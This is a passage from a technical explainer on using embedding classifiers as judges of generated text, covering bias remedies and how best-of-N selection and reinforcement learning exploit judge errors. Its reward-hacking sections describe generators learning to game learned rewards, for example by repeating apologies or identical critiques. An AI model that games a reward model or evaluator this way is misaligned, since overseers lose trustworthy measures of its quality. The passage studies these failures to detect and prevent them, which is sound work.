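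Disagreement isn't always worth preserving, because some of it comes from carelessness and some from the prejudices that Sap and colleagues measured. Giving every label equal weight is therefore also a choice about whose judgement counts. Separate heads need enough raters from each group, and the developer has to collect sensitive information about them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that developers should document systematic disagreement by rater identity and target group instead of averaging it away, but acknowledge the privacy risk. For a contested attribute such as toxicity, documenting disagreement seems better than using a majority label that hides it, provided the raters consent and their identities stay private.

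### Long texts

Length can bias a comparison even when two generators write about the same subjects. Take a paragraph with one toxic sentence, for which z is 3, and four neutral ones, for which z is −3. Scored alone, the toxic sentence gets 0.95. If the paragraph's embedding were simply the average of the five sentence embeddings, a linear head's z would also be an average:

z = (3 + 4 × (−3)) / 5 = −1.8

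The score would then be about 0.14. Even a single neutral sentence would lower the score to 0.50. With a real encoder, the drop may be smaller or larger. A developer can measure it by adding neutral sentences at the beginning and end of short toxic texts and plotting the scores.

Scoring each sentence and keeping the highest score recovers the toxic sentence, but it favours short texts even when the judge classifies every sentence correctly. If 1% of sentences are toxic, independently of each other, about 5% of five-sentence texts contain at least one, compared with 18% of 20-sentence texts. A generator that writes longer answers will look worse per text even if its sentences are no more toxic. Researchers should report the rate per sentence as well, or compare outputs of similar length. Some insults only make sense with the previous sentence, so scoring overlapping pairs of sentences is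 often safer than scoring single ones.

### Remedies and their costs

Dixon and colleagues reduced the imbalance in their training data by adding harmless comments that mention the affected groups. This is the best first remedy for most embedding judges, because retraining the head is quick and the judge keeps its information about whom a text discusses. Finding suitable texts is harder. If all the added comments come from an encyclopedia, the head may learn that formal prose about Muslims is harmless and keep flagging casual remarks about them. Harmless output from the generators under study is a better source.

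Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, reweight the existing examples instead. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments naming a group are toxic, while half of all other comments are. Giving each of the 100 harmless comments nine times the weight of a toxic one removes the link between the name and the label. The method requires only a list of identity terms, and Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss in how well their classifiers generalise. But those 100 comments then carry half the total weight of the comments naming the group, so a few wrong labels among them can badly skew the classifier.

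*NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changes the classifier's training text. The method finds the words that matter most to the classifier, identifies those linked to protected characteristics such as race and religion, and deletes or replaces them, or removes whole sentences. In a BERT toxicity classifier, 23% of the most predictive words were linked to protected characteristics. The method cut the classifier's reliance on these words by 60% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. A judge that relies less on identity words may still have unequal false-positive rates across groups, and one that ignores them may miss abuse that is hateful only because of its target.

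Counterfactual examples keep group names in the training data but weaken their connection to the label. The developer copies each training text, swaps the group's name and gives both versions the same label. This takes little compute with a frozen embedding, but automatic swaps can produce nonsense or turn an insult into a harmless remark. They also help only with terms on the swap list. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing extra training cases like those a model failed, but warn that these may introduce new biases. The developer must keep these cases separate from the test set, or a good result will show only that the head has learned the templates.

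Another approach removes the group's direction from the embedding. If u is a vector of length 1 that points in that direction, the corrected embedding is

e′ = e − (e·u)u

For e = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), e·u is 0.48 and e′ is (0.5, 0.11, −0.08). The new vector has no component along u, so a linear head can no longer use that direction. Greco and colleagues cite earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues that removes information about gender or race from embeddings in a similar way. A developer can estimate u from the average shift in the embedding when a group's name replaces a neutral word, and doesn't have to embed the training texts again.

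Subtracting u may also remove information the judge needs to detect abuse. If the encoder represents hostility towards the group in nearly the same direction as a neutral mention, the subtraction removes both and the judge misses more abuse. The head may also still detect the group from other directions, especially if it is nonlinear. The developer should therefore repeat the swap test and recount the misses after the change.

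Group-specific thresholds don't change the embedding or the head. In the example with 1,000 texts per column, raising the threshold for texts about gay people might cut false flags from 80 to 40, which equalises the false-positive rates at 5%. But it might also cut the number of toxic texts caught from 180 to 150, so more abuse of gay people would go undetected. The method needs a reliable way to detect which group a text mentions, and a rule for texts that mention several. Applying it to dialect is even harder, because the developer would have to guess the writer's dialect before choosing a threshold.

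## When text is optimised to satisfy the judge

A judge whose scores closely match human ratings on ordinary text can fail once someone uses those scores to steer, select or train the generator. These uses favour any text that scores well, including text that the judge wrongly scores as having the desired attribute. Stronger optimisation puts more of this misjudged text in the output.

### How selection collects mistakes

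Suppose a generator writes 16 answers to a prompt and a judge keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Each answer's score is s = t + e, where t is its true quality and e is the judge's error. Let t and e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, which makes the expected winning score 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5. Because t and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average:

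E[t | s] = E[e | s] = s / 2

The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its expected score is the judge's error. A perfect judge would have picked an answer with an expected quality of 1.77. The judge's errors average zero across all 16 answers, so a validation study on random answers would show no bias.

With a more accurate judge, more of the winning score reflects true quality. In general, the share that does is the variance of true quality (t) divided by the variance of the score (s). If the error variance were 0.25, the winner would have an average score of 1.97 and an average true quality of 1.58.

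In this example, true quality keeps rising as the judge chooses from more answers, but in other cases it can fall. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that adds 10 to its score without improving its quality.

| Answers to choose from | Expected winning score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 answers, the top-scoring one usually ranks first because of the flaw in the judge. There is an 82% chance that a validation sample of 200 random answers would contain none affected by that flaw.

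Researchers have studied this problem mostly in reward models, judges whose scores a generator is trained to raise. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a reward model typically has a linear layer on top of a language model's final layer, much like the classifier head in an embedding judge. In 2023, Gao and colleagues optimised text against one reward model and scored it with another they had held out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation by the gap between the two scores, in both best-of-N sampling and training. The gap widens predictably as optimisation gets stronger, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

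### A case from 2021: detoxifying a language model

The best-documented case for toxicity dates from 2021, when Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tried three methods of reducing toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). One method removed web pages from the training data if Perspective scored them above a limit. At the strictest limit, 0.05, only 22% of the pages remained. Another filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping as soon as a BERT classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, the filter returned the lowest-scoring one.

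The third method, PPLM, trains a linear classifier on the language model's internal vectors and shifts those vectors towards low predicted toxicity as the model generates text. This classifier is similar to the classification head of an embedding judge.

The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
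|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Scores were already so low that further improvement on the metric might mean nothing, so Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations from each method, oversampling high-scoring ones. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48. After correcting for the uneven sampling, the researchers found that detoxification had lowered the average human score as well as the automatic one, and that the two averages ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

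The scores of individual texts were much less reliable. Welbl and colleagues report that, among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average toxicity score from human raters dropped almost to zero as the intervention got stronger, while the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective scored as very toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

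The two findings are compatible. Suppose a judge flags 130 of a generator's texts, of which 80 are toxic and 50 harmless. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts but none of the harmless ones, the judge will flag 54 texts, four of them toxic. The share of correct flags falls from 62% to 7% because so few toxic texts remain. A researcher who keeps optimising at that point is mainly removing harmless texts.

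Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With the strictest training filter, its average prediction loss rose from 2.37 to 2.66, about the level of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The loss rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. Among these groups, the increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the standard model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English, which the standard model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in white-aligned English.

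Raters noticed little of this, and their ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from those for the standard model by at most 4%. A model can lose much of its ability to write about a group, or in that group's dialect, while the text it produces still looks fine.

Prediction loss can miss the damage too, especially when the developer filters outputs. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of the outputs can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / n, where n is the text's length in tokens. For 100-token texts and a filter that accepts only 1%, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore block every text about actresses and barely change the loss. A more direct test is to count how often the generator mentions each group before and after detoxification.

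### When one classifier does every job

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective because it would also grade the results. For the output filter, they used a separate classifier to avoid this overlap. Hartmann and colleagues describe a broader overlap, in which researchers used Perspective to label training data, filter the text that language models learn from, and grade the finished models. One example is DExperts, a steering method that combines language models trained on toxic and non-toxic text. Perspective labelled that text and then graded the output.

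In a circular evaluation like this, a model scores better by learning the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flags friendly texts about gay people, a filter based on it removes them from the training data. The model then writes fewer such texts and gets a better toxicity score from Perspective, and the scores alone don't reveal the mistake.

Using a second classifier helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the best-of-16 example, suppose a second judge scores the winning answer. Its errors also have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of r with the first judge's errors. The winner's expected second score is

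1.25 + 1.25r

The second judge gives the true quality, 1.25, when r = 0 and repeats the first judge's inflated 2.5 when r = 1. When r = 0.5, it gives 1.88, which looks like independent confirmation that the text is better than it is.

Two classifiers trained on Jigsaw data are likely to have correlated errors, even if they use different encoders, because they share the same comments, the same definition of toxicity and often the same raters' labels. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's comments, and its documentation warns that it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Perspective has similar trouble with swearing, so if a generator trained to lower its Detoxify scores learns to avoid friendly swearing, its Perspective scores will probably improve too.

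Welbl and colleagues' output filter had this weakness because its BERT classifier was trained on CivilComments, another dataset that Jigsaw labelled. A developer can estimate r by having people rate a sample of texts, subtracting their ratings from each judge's scores on the same scale, and correlating the differences. Noise in the human ratings enters both differences and inflates the estimate, so each text needs several raters.

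### Guiding and reporting with different classifiers

The guiding classifier's score on the finished text mainly shows whether the optimisation worked. *Mix and Match* (2022), which introduced a method for sampling text with a classifier's help, reports this score separately from those of external classifiers, because a method that samples from a classifier will do well on it. DATG also used different classifiers for guiding and reporting.

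Kumar and colleagues measured the difference in their 2022 work on gradient-based sampling by steering GPT-2 towards positive sentiment with a classifier trained on film reviews (SST-2), one trained on Yelp reviews, or both. Three other classifiers then judged the output. The table shows the percentage of texts that each of these three classified as positive.

| Guiding classifier | SST-2 judge | Yelp judge | Judge trained on 15 datasets |
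|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| SST-2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Yelp | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Both | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 |

The SST-2 guide is slightly ahead when scored by the SST-2 judge, while the Yelp guide is six points ahead when scored by the Yelp judge. Each row covers 300 short texts from 15 prompts, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Scores from all three judges indicate that steering worked and that two guides were better than one.

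Sometimes the choice of judge hardly matters. Yu and colleagues scored their generated texts with a sentiment classifier trained on SST and an external one trained on IMDB reviews, and got similar results. However, their steering method learned from labelled text and never used a classifier's score, so it was not optimised to satisfy any particular judge.

Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to optimisation. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reran 12 older systems and scored sentiment with three classifiers. GeDi, which steers generation with a second language model, reached the target sentiment in 97.6% of texts according to one judge and 81.0% according to another. The stricter judge had missed 27% of positive Yelp reviews in an earlier test, so its errors may explain part of GeDi's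 lower score.

In the eight comparisons that Lorandi and Belz could make, the published scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the new averages. DExperts' score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, which is what a generator would get if it ignored the target. Optimisation for the original judge is unlikely to explain the drop, because the three judges used by Kumar and colleagues had given DExperts between 83% and 95%. A fault in the rerun seems more likely, though Lorandi and Belz don't isolate the cause and have no human ratings to show which judge was right.

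Papers don't always make clear which classifier graded the output. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) found that a paper specified a different toxicity classifier from the one in its published evaluation script. The reproduction team had to run both and keep the one whose scores were closer to the original results.

### Optimising against heads on a frozen encoder

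In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) studied classifier heads on a frozen encoder. In their system, a frozen language model and small trained networks turn a text into a vector with 32 numbers for each attribute, and a head predicts each attribute from its 32 numbers. A generator learns to reconstruct the text from the vector. To produce a review with chosen attributes, one can adjust the vector in 50 steps until the heads predict those attributes, then pass it to the generator.

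The heads predicted the right labels, but the generated reviews didn't match them. Across four language models, separate classifiers found the intended attributes 41% to 47% of the time, about the 42.5% expected by chance. One output kept repeating "class" and "kids". The adjusted vectors were three to seven times farther from those of real reviews than the vectors that worked. Neither the heads nor the generator had learned to handle vectors that far from real ones.

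Penalising distance from the real vectors raised accuracy from 43.0% to 57.5% with GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% with Llama 3.2 1B. A small network that predicted the average vector of real reviews with the chosen labels, without optimising against the heads, reached 67.7% with GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama.

An embedding judge that scores finished text is harder to exploit this way, because the generator has to find real words that produce a high score. Kumar and colleagues found in early experiments that most of their best-scoring solutions were garbled unless they forced each vector back to that of a real token. The judge can still make mistakes on text made of real words, and someone who wants to mislead it can often change its verdict with small edits.

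### Training against a learned reward

Training can exploit a judge more thoroughly than selection, because the generator learns which features score well and uses them in later texts. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the generator's texts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) notes that if the reward model works on embeddings, the generator can produce them as a by-product of writing, so scoring adds almost no computation.

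Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used a reward model alone, the scores it gave rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses, and even to the language models' reasoning, which wasn't explicitly scored.

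Generated text can exploit even a trivial preference in the judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour responses containing apologies. The generator kept producing apologies, and training collapsed.

Fixing one flaw in a reward may expose another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when its critiques of an answer resembled human ones. The first reward measured how many of the human points the critiques covered, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises unnecessary points, but after longer training the model repeated identical critiques. Its similarity reward kept rising while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the LLM that measured similarity to check for repetition first.

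None of these reward models was a toxicity or sentiment head on a text embedding. The closest study in design, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), used a linear head on frozen representations to choose image captions. Heads that were more accurate at comparing pairs of captions didn't necessarily choose better captions in best-of-N sampling. Retraining on verified captions from the generator improved selection but lowered accuracy on the benchmark. A developer who plans to use an embedding judge for selection should therefore test how well it selects from the generator's own samples.

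### Signs of a gamed score

Steering text to satisfy a judge moves its perplexity away from the unsteered baseline. In the sentiment experiment by Kumar and colleagues, GeDi scored 99% with the SST-2 judge, but its perplexity was 268.7, compared with 38.6 without steering. A grammar classifier accepted only 54% of its texts. Very low perplexity, such as FUDGE's 10.3, is also suspicious because it can come from repetition. High perplexity doesn't prove that text is damaged, since Lorandi and Belz measured 1,911 for one prompted language model whose output looked fairly fluent on a measure that corrects for rare words.

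**The text becomes repetitive.** In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small model directly on a judge's scores raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6, while the paper's own method lowered it to 7.5. The directly trained model also put stray non-English tokens into its stories. Counting distinct word pairs can be a misleading way to measure variety, because random words look diverse. In Bing and Shao's experiments, the garbled text scored highest on this measure.

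Bing and Shao also tested their method on sentiment alone. One outside classifier found the intended sentiment in 50% of the texts and another in 92%. The texts had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text written from the vector of a real review. Bing and Shao attribute the 92% to the second classifier's tendency to label garbled text positive, but that fits badly with its 83% accuracy on negative targets. It may have responded to isolated emotional words. Either way, its score doesn't measure whether the texts work as reviews.

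*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines reward over-optimisation as a score that keeps improving while quality, measured by held-out evaluations or human judgement, eventually gets worse. Human ratings that stop improving while the score still improves are an earlier warning, but a small sample can't show this reliably. If people find 10% of 300 texts toxic, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a real improvement of two points could easily go unnoticed.

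Reading the best-scoring texts is a cheap additional check. Fifty of them would probably have revealed the apologies.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to optimise less. Choosing from 16 texts instead of 1,000 gives a rare flaw fewer chances to win. During training, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

reward = score − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original generators give the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained generator makes a text 1,000 times more likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.69. The average of ln(p_new/p_old) over the trained generator's texts is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N when there are no ties, which is 1.8 for 16 texts and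 5.9 for 1,000.

The penalty also discourages changes that the judge scores correctly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* criticises it for this and instead allows larger changes where the reward model's predictions are reliable. Over-optimisation also affects methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that these methods can degrade before finishing one pass over their data.

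A threshold also limits how far text is optimised to satisfy the judge. Kumar and colleagues require the toxicity classifier's score to stay below a threshold, and once it does, their method optimises only for likely text. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced toxicity and barely affected perplexity. In their sentiment experiments, however, stricter constraints made the texts less varied.

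Averaging the scores of several guiding judges cancels some of their errors. With two judges whose errors are independent, instead of one judge, the expected true quality of the highest-scoring of 16 texts rises from 1.25 to 1.44, and the amount by which its score overstates that quality falls from 1.25 to 0.72. Averaging would help less if the judges were trained on the same labels.

Developers can also repair the judge. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one written to exploit the judge, and found severe failures on some types of exploit. Its remedy estimates the directions linked to these exploits and removes them from the head's weights, much as a developer can remove a group's direction from an embedding. This requires examples of the exploit, whereas Baldo and colleagues look for new exploits during training. A language model regularly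 reads the generator's output and writes penalties for habits that the reward model seems to score highly. Their method still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the habits the method found.

A held-out judge should differ from the guiding one in its labels, its encoder and preferably its developer. The generator's developers should use it rarely. If they save 16 versions of the generator during training and keep the one that the held-out judge scores highest, that judge has become a guiding classifier too, and its score for the chosen version will be too high.

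The strongest safeguard is to have people label text written after the optimisation, when the judge's old error rates may no longer apply. The sample should also include texts with low toxicity scores, since a generator trained against a toxicity judge may have learned to write insults that the judge misses. Retraining the judge on these labels slows over-optimisation, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that each round helps less than the one before. For the final comparison, labelling about 430 randomly chosen outputs from before optimisation and 430 from after it gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of toxic outputs from 10% to 5%.
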